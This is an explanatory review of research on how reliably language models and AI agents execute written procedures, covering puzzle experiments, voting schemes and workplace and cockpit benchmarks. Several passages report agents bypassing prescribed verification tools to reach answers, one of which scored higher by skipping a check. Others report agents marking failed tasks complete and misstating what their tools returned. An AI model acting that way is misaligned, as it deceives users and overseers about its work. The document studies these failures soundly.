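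Neural networks that run a program by calling smaller ones had learned from short inputs and then failed on longer ones. Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, closed this gap for four small programs (addition and three sorting methods). They trained such a network on step-by-step records of each program, rewritten so that the program called itself to deal with the rest of the problem. To add two numbers, the network adds one column of digits, moves left, and calls addition again. Its internal memory resets to zero at each call, so it can't come to depend on the length of the number.

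The reset made it possible to prove how the network would behave on infinitely many inputs by checking a finite set of cases. A column in decimal addition has two digits and a carry, which makes 200 combinations, and there are a few more cases where a number ends. If the network handles each of these correctly and moves correctly to the next column, it can add numbers of any length.

No similar list of cases exists for a language model reading a handbook, because its input can be any text. Several later experiments nevertheless keep the idea of starting afresh at each step. They use step-level delivery, in which an outside program gives the model one instruction at a time and controls the sequence. This can improve accuracy, but the evidence comes from trials rather than proof.

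### Why the same input can lead to different actions

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses each piece of text. At a temperature of zero, the model always chooses the most probable piece, so every run with the same input should produce the same output.

In practice small differences can remain, because computers round their results. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server often processes several users' requests in a batch, and the batch's size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The difference is usually too small to matter. But when two candidates are almost equally probable, it can reverse their ranking, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on which one is selected. Engineers can force a fixed order of addition, but this slows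 the computation.

A model that gives the same output every time can still be wrong. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested the model DeepSeek-R1 on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as needed and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With random sampling, the model solved 18.2% of the puzzles with eight disks. At a temperature of zero, which removes the random sampling, its success on them collapsed. If a model always makes the same wrong choice in a procedure, it fails in every run, while random variation leaves a chance that another attempt will differ.

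### Tests that supply the plan

A model may fail a long task because it chose a bad plan, lacked some knowledge, or carried out a good plan badly. Only the last matters for a written procedure, because the procedure supplies the plan. Sinha and colleagues built a test that isolates this kind of failure.

In one study, researchers gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. Nearly all the models did the first turn almost perfectly. But when the models had to answer directly, without writing out any working, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the small and medium-sized models in this part of the study, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

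Accuracy also fell from turn to turn, so the basic formula did not fit. The researchers considered whether the growing length of the conversation reduced accuracy or whether the model's own earlier errors made new ones more likely. To separate these effects, they replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even with a perfect history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, and it fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Larger models lost much less accuracy with length, and the largest were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but they still made more mistakes when it did. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suggest that it arises because training teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of a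 text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate working before they answer, did not show the effect. The Qwen3 reasoning models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewards correct results, or because the software removes old working from the conversation, so they start each turn afresh.

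The researchers also tried remedies on the weaker models. Telling the models to check the previous total gave mixed results, because the checks used up the space available for text and contained their own arithmetic errors. Deleting old turns worked better, and it suits a running total because only the latest value matters. In the electrical fire, however, a model that had lost the earlier turns would not know whether anyone had confirmed that the fire was out, so the outside program would have to keep that fact and supply it again.

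Finally, the researchers named many words in a single turn and looked for the most words a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without writing out their working, even very large models failed beyond about six words. The reasoning models of 2025 did far better. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Their makers have since replaced all four, so these figures are not the limits of models in late 2026.

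By the basic formula, 2,176 steps at 80% corresponds to about 99.99% reliability per step, which would give 99.9% over a 14-step checklist. This is evidence that language models can carry out a dozen simple instructions in order. But looking up a word and adding its number is easier than most items on a checklist. Nothing in the task changes while the model works, and no step requires judgement. Sinha and colleagues say that success on their test is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks.

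### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

The Apple study drew much more attention, partly because its result looked damaging. A puzzle with *N* disks needs at least 2^*N* − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution without changing the rules. Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning models from early 2025 solved small puzzles but almost none beyond a certain number of disks.

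They then put the solution method into the prompt, so the model only had to carry it out. Performance did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same point. The same thing happened with Checker Jumping, a puzzle in which red and blue pieces have to change places along a row. If the models had failed only because they couldn't find the method, supplying it should have helped.

Lawsen (2025) objected to the scoring in a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote largely with the AI model Claude Opus. In one replication on social media, a model had stopped partway through its list of moves and written that this was to keep the answer from getting too long. Lawsen argued that the study counted such choices as failures to reason. He also pointed out that some versions of another puzzle, about crossing a river, had no solution, so no model could have passed them.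 When he asked several models for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks, they did very well. He reported no exact success rate and said he had run too few trials for firm statistics.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the river puzzles with six or more pairs of people and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but kept their conclusion. By Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens (pieces of text) per move, the models had room for about 6,400 moves, yet with eight disks, which need 255 moves, the first error typically came at around move 40. Most models also failed the river puzzle with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve.

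The limit on output therefore doesn't explain the early errors, though a model that cut its answer short before reaching the limit would also fail early. The results with short programs are compatible with Apple's, because a model can write a method as code and still make mistakes when it carries out the steps itself. Sinha and colleagues draw the same distinction and attribute the failures to execution.

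Lawsen's test also suggests a sensible way to use language models with fixed procedures. If a model can translate a written procedure into a program, people can inspect the program before an ordinary computer runs it. The program would still be unable to check conditions that no sensor detects.

### A million steps with voting

Engineers have long built reliable equipment from less reliable parts by repeating work and comparing the results. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

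Their system, MAKER, used a separate call to the model for every move. Each call contained the method, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. Since no call included the rest of the history, confused output from earlier calls could not build up in the prompt.

For each move, the system asked for answers until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. Suppose that there are only two candidates, and that each vote is right with probability *p*. For every sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, there is a mirror image in which each right vote becomes wrong and each wrong vote right, so that the wrong answer wins. The winning sequence contains *k* more right votes than wrong ones, which makes it (*p* / (1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as its mirror image. The right answer therefore wins with probability

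P(correct step) = *p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

If each vote is right 99.9% of the time, requiring a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of completing all the moves without error. Requiring a lead of three raises the chance to 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need few extra votes per step.

Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning, because it was the cheapest commercial model for the job. It completed the puzzle with no errors. As the researchers acknowledge, a short conventional program can also solve the Tower of Hanoi, so the achievement is carrying out the steps reliably rather than solving the puzzle.

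One complete run is better evidence of how reliable single moves are than of whether the next run will succeed. If all the moves were alike, a million correct decisions in a row would imply, with 95% confidence, an error rate per move of at most about three in a million after voting.

The method assumes that somebody has already divided the task into small steps. The program must also be able to tell whether two answers are the same, which is easy when the answer is a disk and a peg but harder when it is a paragraph. At every step, the right answer must be more likely than any wrong one, and errors must be independent, so that a second vote is unlikely to repeat the first one's mistake.

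The researchers tested whether errors were independent. In two trial runs over 10,000 sampled steps, the model never got the same step wrong twice. In the full task, however, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than chance would predict. These shared errors were most common when the software accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Long answers were much less accurate, since a model that had gone wrong tended to keep repeating itself. MAKER therefore discarded any answer that was over 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and requested a new one. This reduced the shared errors but did not eliminate the difficult steps, one of which took 18 rounds of voting.

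Sinha and colleagues had found that voting helped very little in their own test, probably because all their votes came from the same conversation, which contained earlier mistakes. MAKER instead generated each vote from a clean description of the current position.

On the electrical fire checklist, a model that was right 99% of the time at each step would complete all 14 steps in 87% of runs without voting. With voting to a lead of three, it would fail in only about one run in 69,000. That figure assumes the votes err independently, which would be hard to achieve in a cockpit. All the votes would rely on the same instruments, so a broken sensor would affect every vote. They would also come from the same training. If that training left a model believing that a standby battery should stay armed, the belief may affect vote after vote.

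### Steps that a model keeps getting wrong

Pushkin and Abbé (2026) showed in *LEAD* that this kind of repeated error does occur. They tested newer models on Checker Jumping, again with the method in the prompt. The puzzle takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves with *n* pieces of each colour, so 13 of each require 195 moves.

On the Tower of Hanoi, the model o4-mini's errors were spread fairly evenly across steps, and its error rate was at most 8% at any step in puzzles of up to 12 disks. Errors this low and even suit voting. On Checker Jumping, o4-mini made almost no errors at most steps, but it was wrong more than half the time at a few steps once there were 12 or more pieces of each colour. GPT-5.2 had such steps with 15 pieces of each colour.

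Voting makes a step less reliable when the model's most common answer is wrong. If a model is right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes cuts its success rate to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten cuts it to under 2%. Pushkin and Abbé found that voting on isolated steps did stall in this way. With 17 pieces of each colour, GPT-5.2 often gave the same wrong answer in all 17 initial votes, so even a unanimous vote did not prove that the step was right.

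In most of their mistakes, the models chose the right move but copied the board wrongly. In a long row of identical red pieces, o4-mini would leave one out, while GPT-5.2 would add an extra blue one. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the pieces would help, but they did not test this. The wording and layout of a procedure written for a model can cause errors unrelated to the difficulty of the task. The Cessna list, for example, names the cabin vents twice, once to close them and once to open them.

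The remedy the researchers did test, LEAD, gives the model a little more context. It first collects several independent answers for the next step and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they don't, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it. The program keeps only the predictions that match the moves already made and chooses the next step by a vote among them.

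A model can be much more accurate on a difficult step if it starts a few moves earlier. With 15 pieces of each colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right half the time when it started from that step, and every time when it started two moves earlier. A clean context therefore protects a model from its past mistakes, but it can also remove information that would have prevented a new one.

With LEAD, o4-mini solved 76% of the puzzles with 13 pieces of each colour, whereas the methods that treated each step in isolation had failed beyond 11. GPT-5.2 solved all its puzzles with 13 to 16 pieces and 80% of those with 17. For the 17-piece puzzles, the researchers had to increase the number of initial votes to 70 to make a false agreement less likely, and each solution used about 43.5 million tokens for 323 moves. Both models ran at a low reasoning setting, and some of the hard steps might not have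 been hard at a higher one. The results predate the leading models of late 2026.

Testers can find a consistent error more easily than a rare random one. If an airline ran each step of a checklist through a model a hundred times, it would almost certainly discover any step that fails half the time. It would have to repeat the tests whenever the model changed, because Pushkin and Abbé found that different models have largely different hard steps. Their finding also suggests that votes from several different models would be more independent than repeated votes from one, though the researchers did not try this.

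## Tests on written workplace procedures

Office procedures seldom have the exact rules of a puzzle, and the person following them seldom sees the whole situation. People write them for experienced colleagues, so they may leave out how to do a step such as verifying a patient's insurance. Researchers have turned these documents into benchmarks to test whether AI agents can follow them. Some have also checked whether agents that reached the right answer had followed the rules, and in many runs they had not.

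### How the benchmarks work

In a typical test, the agent receives a standard operating procedure, the details of one case, and tools for looking up information or doing calculations. The tools imitate real systems by returning results that the researchers prepared earlier, so the test is repeatable. The agent gives its final answer in a fixed format, and a program compares it with the correct one. The software also records the tool calls.

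*SOP-Bench* (2026), by Nandi, Datta and colleagues, mostly at Amazon, contains 2,411 tasks of this kind across 12 business domains, including healthcare, dangerous goods, aircraft inspection and fraud detection. Industry experts drafted the procedures. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then refined the text and generated the tools, the cases and the expected results, which the experts checked. On average, a procedure is about 1,400 tokens long, or roughly two pages, and comes with nine tools.

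The team wanted the benchmark's procedures to be as untidy as real ones, so they included ambiguous wording and tangential details, and supplied some procedures with tools that look useful but have no part in the task. As an example of a real procedure, they cite a patient-registration document from a Texas university in which two separate steps tell staff to verify the insurance, with no explanation of how to do it or why it has to happen twice.

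### What SOP-Bench found

Nandi and colleagues tested eleven language models from 2024 and 2025 in two kinds of agent, one that calls tools directly and one, called ReAct, that writes out some reasoning before each call. Claude 4 Opus in the ReAct agent did best, giving the right answer in 72% of tasks, averaged over the procedures.

The pairing scored 94% or more on six of the 13 procedures behind that average and 65% or less on another six. Occasional random slips would not produce such a wide gap between procedures of similar length. The model seems instead to fail repeatedly at the same points, as some models did in the checker puzzles, although mistakes in the benchmark could also cause the gap.

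No pairing did best on every procedure. The best one for registering patients got every task right, while the best one for Know Your Business, a procedure for verifying business customers, got only 58% right.

Some newer models scored lower than older ones. In the ReAct agent, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 68.3%, about four points below Claude 4 Opus, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 63.3%, about five points below Claude 4 Sonnet. In the agent that calls tools directly, the newer versions scored at most 1.5 points lower. A company that upgrades its model without repeating its tests could therefore get worse results.

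Scores also depended heavily on the program around the model. On the aircraft inspection procedure, Claude 4 Opus scored 45% when it called tools directly and 97% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score on a video annotation procedure fell from 37% to 20.8% when it had 20 tools beyond the six it needed.

The benchmark records the share of tasks that the agent itself marks as complete. Claude 4 Opus marked at least 99% of tasks complete on every procedure, including the one where only 27% of its answers were right, so marking a task complete was almost no evidence that it had succeeded.

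### Why a right answer can hide a skipped step

Nandi and colleagues kept the traces but scored only completion and the final answer, and they invited others to add measures of the steps. Scoring the steps matters because many of them exist to catch rare problems. Suppose a procedure requires a sanctions check on every new customer, and 98 customers in 100 have nothing against them. An agent that never runs the check and approves everyone will be right 98% of the time, but it will wrongly approve the two customers the check is meant to catch.

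An agent can also get the answer from a source other than the prescribed check. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) reports an example from SOP-Bench's procedure for inspecting warehouse packages. One step requires the agent to validate the barcode with a tool. Because of a programming error, the tool's output depended on whether the purchase order number was even, and it disagreed with the benchmark's stored result in 62 of 150 cases. An agent that followed the procedure perfectly could therefore score at most 58.7%.

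The model DeepSeek V3.2 scored 57% when it had the whole procedure in its prompt, but it read the barcode result directly from the case data instead of relying on the tool. When the researchers gave it the steps one at a time, it used the tool as instructed and its score fell to 45%, which means that bypassing the check had raised its score.

Some newer benchmarks check the changes an agent has made to a database. Microsoft gives the example of a travel-support agent that tells a customer it has added a quiet-room request to a hotel booking, while the field for special requests is still empty. Checking the booking would reveal the error, which a grader that reads only the reply might miss. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, also grades its test of office work by the final state of the databases, not by the steps the agent took.

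The database shows when an agent failed to make a required change, but not when it skipped a check, because looking something up usually doesn't change the data. An agent that verified a customer's identity and one that didn't can leave identical records, much as the Cessna's switches end up in nearly the same positions whether or not the pilot has dealt with a fire.

### Successes that broke the rules

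In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) of Amadeus, a travel technology company, tried to count the runs that outcome scoring wrongly marks as successes. They used τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer service for an airline or an online shop while a second language model plays the customer. The agent must follow a written policy on matters such as who may cancel a ticket. The policy is more a set of rules than a numbered list of steps, so the benchmark mostly tests whether the agent avoids forbidden acts and makes required checks, and order matters less.

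Their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, scores each run on four axes:

- Utility is success by the benchmark's own criterion.
- Efficiency covers time, tokens, tool calls and needless actions.
- Interaction quality covers how well the agent served the customer, including whether it respected the customer's stated wishes and answered every question.
- Procedural integrity covers whether the agent obeyed the policy, described it accurately, did what it claimed to have done, and correctly reported what its tools returned.

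A success then has to pass six yes-or-no checks, four on integrity and two on interaction quality. If *U* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and each *I* is 1 for a check passed and 0 for a check failed, the stricter score is

*U*′ = *U* × *I*₁ × *I*₂ × *I*₃ × *I*₄ × *I*₅ × *I*₆

so a single violation turns a success into a failure. Cao and colleagues call the successes that fail a check "corrupt". They ran each task four times.

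| Model and setting | Success by the benchmark | Success with all checks passed | Share of successes reclassified | Tasks with all four runs clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 27% | 24% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% | 56% | 4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68% | 16% | 76% | 3% |
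| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 2% |

In the shop tests, Mistral scored higher than Kimi on the benchmark's own measure but much lower on the stricter one. Anyone who relied on the benchmark's measure to choose between them for a job with binding rules would have picked the worse model.

The last column is closest to what a company would want to know before relying on an agent. If GPT-5's runs in the shop had been independent and all tasks equally hard, it would have had four clean runs in a row on 0.58⁴, or 11%, of tasks. The actual figure was 24%, so the clean runs were concentrated on certain tasks. It may therefore be possible to find out which kinds of task a model handles dependably, even when its average is poor.

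Many of these violations were false statements rather than skipped steps. In the airline runs, acting against the policy or leaving out a required check made up between 24% and 35% of each model's violations, while misdescribing the policy made up between 26% and 48%. In one run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, but then transferred her to a human colleague with a note that called her a Gold member. The benchmark passed the run because GPT-5 had done the lookup and changed nothing in the database. Kimi also did the required lookup for another customer, but told the customer that a flight left at 5 p.m. when the tool had returned 23:00.

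GPT-5 was also the judge in this study, so it graded its own runs. The researchers read all 131 successful airline runs that it had flagged for violations and agreed with it on 94% to 95% of them, so most of the flags are correct. This check does not measure how many violations GPT-5 missed, in its own runs or in the others.

While reading the runs, the researchers also found faults in the benchmark. In one case the agent correctly refused to change a ticket and offered to book a new one. The simulated customer accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to make the booking. The run passed, but it would have failed if the agent had made the booking, because the benchmark counted any change to the database as a failure.

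### Rule violations in runs with perfect scores

Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, looked for rules that a program could extract and check without human help. Their tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to turn an agent's written instructions into a list of rules. In the airline setting, this produced 68 rules about what the agent may write and 36 about the order and combination of its actions. The tool then uses a language model to compare each trace with the rules.

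AgentPex checked 424 traces from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. It found at least one violation in 48 of the 58 runs (83%) in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect score.

Of the 723 violations AgentPex counted in Claude's runs, 449 broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, a mistake that seldom affects the customer. In one run, Claude correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings but did not reread the records to confirm that the cancellations had gone through. AgentPex marked this as a departure from the expected plan, but a language model had written that plan, so it is doubtful whether the agent broke any rule its employer had set.

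Other violations were clearly serious. In seven instances, the model o4-mini skipped the required identity check before changing an account. In 11 instances, Claude did arithmetic without the calculator tool its instructions required. Its answers may have been right, but the trace contains no calculation to check.

All three models in the study are old by the standards of late 2026, and the rates may have changed a lot since. Newer rates would be just as hard to interpret, because a count of violations means little until somebody has decided which rules are binding. Sharma and colleagues ask how a designer should separate commands that an agent must obey from instructions that are only advice, and most prompts don't make that distinction.

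### Handing over one step at a time

Schabert works at Amazon Web Services, whose parent company produced SOP-Bench, and Peters works at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich. They began by rewriting the benchmark's procedures with the keywords of RFC 2119, an internet standards convention in which MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD a recommendation and MAY an option. They also named the exact tool for each step and spelled out the decision thresholds and unusual cases.

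In a preliminary study on 12 procedures, the rewriting raised DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy from 61% to 83%. Adding the keywords alone had almost no effect, so the gain seems to have come from the added detail, much as better-written procedures had helped pilots. But the explicit thresholds sometimes let the model infer the answer without calling the tools, and the share of its right answers that lacked proper tool use rose from 0.3% to 5.1%.

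The main experiment asked what changes when the model cannot see the whole procedure. Schabert and Peters ran 15,475 trials on 13 procedures with four models whose weights are public. In one condition, the model had the full rewritten procedure in its prompt. In the other, they used step-level delivery:

1. The model asks a server for the procedure, and the server returns the first step only.
2. The model carries out that step, calling a tool if the step requires one.
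3. It sends the server a short structured report of what it did and concluded.
4. The server returns the next step, and this continues to the end.

The model's input includes the earlier conversation but not the upcoming steps. In the million-move Tower of Hanoi experiment, by contrast, every call started afresh.

To measure whether a run followed the procedure, the researchers compared the tools the model called with the tools they expected for that case:

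coverage = (number of expected tools called) / (number of expected tools)

A run counted as adherent if its coverage was at least one half. A grounded success is a correct answer from an adherent run. The main figures cover 12 procedures and leave out one that branched too widely for this measure.

| Model | Adherent runs, whole procedure → step by step | Grounded success, whole procedure → step by step | Change in ordinary accuracy |
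|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B (small) | 76% → 95% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 points, within chance |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 points |

Adherence rose for every model. The share of trials in which a model reached the right answer without following the procedure fell from 2.1–4.5% to 0.2–0.3%. The design partly explains these changes, since the server withholds the next step until the model reports on the current one.

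The small model gained most from step-level delivery, which kept it following the procedure. It had the same text and tools as the others but often lost track of its place in a long document. About two thirds of its gain in grounded success came from cases it had already been getting right, but without enough tool calls. Even with step-level delivery, almost a third of its runs did not end in a grounded success, and it remained well behind the larger models when they had the whole procedure in their prompts.

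Know Your Business was the clearest case of models giving right answers without following the procedure. With the whole procedure in the prompt, between 31% and 49% of each model's right answers came from non-adherent runs, which Schabert and Peters define as runs that called fewer than half of the prescribed verification tools. They write that these runs used none of the tools, but under their definition some may have used a few. They do not separately report the share that used none.

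DeepSeek V3.2 answered 73 of the 90 cases in this procedure correctly from the full text, but only 37 of those answers came from adherent runs, meaning runs with adequate tool use. With step-level delivery, it answered 35 correctly, all in adherent runs. Judged by correct answers alone, its performance fell by about half, but the number of correct answers from adherent runs barely changed. Kimi K2.5's total also fell, from 71 to 54, but its correct answers from adherent runs rose from 37 to 54.

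### What step-level delivery costs

The three larger models all lost ordinary accuracy, by too much to attribute to chance. If a company cares only about the answer and can tolerate shortcuts, the full procedure in the prompt is the better choice for these models. They did not gain grounded success either. Kimi and DeepSeek showed no clear change, while GLM 5 fell by 2.9 points when the researchers pooled all its runs and rose by 0.8 when they weighted each procedure equally.

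Step-level delivery also cost between 2.1 and 2.9 times as much, because the software sent the whole conversation to the model again at every step. For Kimi, the cost per case rose from 2.1 to 4.4 cents and the time from 37 to 81 seconds. The software did not use caching, a common technique that reuses the processing of earlier text and would have reduced the extra cost. A few cents hardly matter for verifying a business customer, but the added delay could matter in an emergency. A cockpit checklist would have shorter steps, so the delay would have to be measured there.

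The money spent on step-level delivery mainly buys a more orderly record. On the dangerous goods procedure, GLM 5's runs followed six different sequences of tool calls when the model had the full text, and one with step-level delivery. An auditor can compare runs much more easily when they follow the same sequence. Across all the procedures, the share of adherent runs that took the most common sequence rose by between 4 and 14 percentage points, but the rise was statistically clear only for DeepSeek and GLM 5. The small model used more sequences with step-level delivery than with the full text.

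### How much the measure of adherence proves

Coverage is a weak test of whether somebody followed a procedure. The experiment did not measure conformance, which is a far higher standard. Coverage does not depend on the order of the calls, their inputs or how the model used the results. Extra calls carry no penalty, even if the procedure forbids them. The Cessna fire list, for example, names eight kinds of control. By this measure, a pilot who touched any four of them, in any order and to any setting, would have followed the list, even if the pilot also reset a circuit breaker.

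When Schabert and Peters counted a run as successful only if the model called every expected tool, the advantage of step-level delivery reversed for two models. GLM 5 made all the expected calls in 87% of runs with the full procedure and 84% with step-level delivery. Kimi K2.5 made them in 89% of runs with the full procedure and 83% with step-level delivery. Step-level delivery may stop models from ignoring the procedure altogether without stopping the better models from missing single steps.

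Even the stricter count is uncertain, because SOP-Bench does not list the tools that each case requires. For two branching procedures, the researchers inferred the list from the tools that most of the correct full-procedure runs had called, which favours the full-procedure condition. When they inferred it from correct step-level runs instead, the step-level condition came out ahead. They found a neutral way to derive the list for only two of the 12 procedures. Unsupported answers fell for the small model under every definition they tried, but for the three larger models the result depended on the definition.

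Several other choices could have tilted the comparison towards step-level delivery:

- Before the main runs, the researchers corrected faulty procedures with the help of step-level records only, and on the same tasks that they later scored.
- Step-level delivery came with extra instructions, such as to treat an empty reply from a tool as success. The advice suits an imitation tool, but an empty reply from a real one may mean that the action failed.
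- The server's control over the sequence and the shorter instructions arrived together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Schabert's employer has an interest in the benchmark, but he and Peters published its defects in detail and reported the results that count against their own method. They also plan to release the traces, which would let others apply a stricter measure. The larger limitation is that each model did each task only once in each condition, so the experiment shows how runs differ across many cases but not whether a model that handled a case properly would do so again.

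The records contain two kinds of evidence, the model's reports that it has finished each step and a log of its tool calls. The server moves on when the model reports a step finished, and the design, as described, does not check the report first. Such a report resembles the grey box that a Boeing 777 pilot clicks for a checklist item without a sensor. The log is stronger evidence because software outside the model writes it, and the researchers calculated adherence from it. But a log entry proves only that the model called the tool, and the model may not have used its reply.

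### Branches and conditions

Step-level delivery helped most where models had been neglecting the procedure. Averaged over the four models, grounded success rose by 40 points on Traffic Spoofing, a fraud-detection procedure, and by 13 on patient registration. It fell by 22 points on video classification and by 14 on the harder of two procedures for detecting abuse of referral schemes. Schabert and Peters attribute the losses to branching, because a model given only the current step can't look ahead to where a decision leads. They give no margins of error for single procedures, so these figures are approximate.

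The referral procedure is informative because it has 12 decision points and models had done well on it before. Nandi and colleagues report an average of 84% on it, compared with 28% on the video annotation procedure. The video annotation procedure has only two decision points, but its text is much longer. They suggest that models may find it harder to locate the relevant information in a long document than to follow branches, but caution that the two procedures differ in other ways, including the number of tools.

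In the later experiment, the three larger models achieved grounded success on 94% to 96% of the referral cases when they could read the whole procedure, and on 83% to 85% when they could not. They could evidently handle the branches, but hiding the rest of the procedure made this harder, just as starting from an isolated position had made some puzzle moves harder.

In one customer-service procedure, two steps required the model to decide whether a complaint was resolved or had to go to a supervisor. The text described the supervisor case first, and a model working one step at a time chose that case before considering whether the complaint was resolved. In the pilot runs, giving the model one step at a time scored 14 points lower than giving it the full procedure. An AI agent found the fault in the step records and put the "resolved" case first, all within a minute, and the gap shrank to 4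 points. A run with the full procedure would have produced only a wrong answer, and someone would have had to search whole conversations for the cause.

A system that faithfully follows a procedure one step at a time exposes bad writing that a system reading the whole text may work around without reporting it. That helps the people who maintain the procedure, but it is dangerous until they find the fault, because the system will make the same mistake on every case of that type.

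Other benchmarks also suggest that models struggle with conditional instructions. AgentIF, which Qi and colleagues published in 2025, tests models on long instructions like those agents receive. As Schabert and Peters summarise it, even the best model followed fewer than 30% of the instructions perfectly, and many failures on conditional instructions came from misjudging whether the condition was true. They also cite a finding from SOP-Maze, a collection of complicated business procedures, that the structure of a procedure affects how models fail. SOP-Maze has no tools for an agent to call, according to Nandi and colleagues, so it can't be used to test whether a model would carry out the steps.

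In this experiment, the model chose every branch. Schabert and Peters propose that a future version of the server choose the next step from what the tools return, as the Boeing 777's checklist does at branches with a sensor. This would remove a source of error wherever a tool reports the condition as a plain value, such as a risk score above a threshold. The model would still have to judge from the customer's letter whether the complaint is resolved.

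## Tests in a simulated cockpit

In many of the office tests, skipping a step did not change what the agent saw next, because the tools returned answers that researchers had prepared in advance. In an aircraft, a skipped step affects the next reading because the underlying problem continues. An electrical fire, for example, keeps burning while current still reaches it. Yuan and colleagues at Beihang University in China built AeroCopilotBench to test language models under these conditions. They believe it is the first benchmark in which models carry out a particular aircraft type's procedures in a cockpit that responds to their actions.

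### How the cockpit works

The model plays the pilot monitoring. At the start it receives a message written as if from the pilot flying, who does not intervene again. The model has four tools for operating the cockpit and eight for looking up information such as weather, airport data, aircraft performance and regulations. Every task offers the same 12 tools, so the selection gives no hint about the fault.

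Each time the model sets a control, the software does the following:

1. It checks the setting against the safety rules that depend on the aircraft's current state. It records any violation but does not block the action.
2. It moves the control.
3. It checks the task's transition rules, which list the conditions for a change in the aircraft, such as an engine starting.
4. If the conditions hold, it updates the hidden facts and the instruments that depend on them.

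To start the engine, a model has to move the fuel and ignition controls until the conditions hold, then read the instruments to find out whether the engine has started, because it can't set the engine to "running" directly. Some conditions concern earlier actions, such as whether the model has already turned on the fuel pump. The software never alerts the model that it has broken a safety rule. The same starting state and the same tool calls always produce the same result, so anyone with the log can replay a run and check its score.

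### Tasks, goals and safety rules

In the researchers' notation, a task is

*Q* = (*s*₀, *u*, *T*, *G*, *P*, *C*)

where *s*₀ is the starting state of the aircraft, *u* is the instruction and *T* is the set of transition rules. *G* contains the goals that must hold when the run ends, *P* contains the critical goals among them, and *C* contains the safety rules that apply throughout. The model sees the instruction and whatever it reads from the cockpit, but not the goals or the safety rules.

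Most safety rules forbid a setting while some condition holds, such as open vents while a fire burns. Others forbid a setting for the whole run, such as turning off the second avionics bus during a voltage fault in cloud. A few require the model to do something early, such as establishing the best gliding speed within its first few actions after an engine failure.

Procedures for the same aircraft can conflict. In an electrical fire, the pilot turns off the standby battery first. In a forced landing, Cessna tells the pilot not to touch its switch until a landing is assured. A model that applied only the general rule of cutting the electricity in an emergency would get one of them wrong.

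The benchmark has 73 tasks and applies 259 safety rules to them. Thirty-six tasks use the Cessna 172S, and 37 use the Piper PA-44-180, a light aircraft with two engines and retractable landing gear. The researchers created the tasks from 12 scenarios by changing the starting settings or the branch of the procedure that applies. Ten tasks involve the electrical fire, only some of which require the model to restore power.

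Before the tests, Yuan and colleagues ran two simple programs on every task. One ended the run immediately and had to score zero, while the other followed a reference solution and had to meet every goal without breaking a rule. They also looked for loopholes using a language model that was not among those tested, and checked each rule against the handbook by hand.

To pass, a model must meet every goal and break no safety rule. This standard is much closer to conformance than counting tool calls, but a model can still pass without conforming. The goals and rules mainly concern how the model sets the controls, so it could apparently pass the electrical fire task without looking for open circuit breakers, which is step 10 of Cessna's list. It could also open the vents without checking the fire warning, as long as the fire happened to be out, although Cessna requires the pilot to be sure that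 it is. The logs record every reading, so a stricter scorer could find these cases.

### What the twelve models achieved

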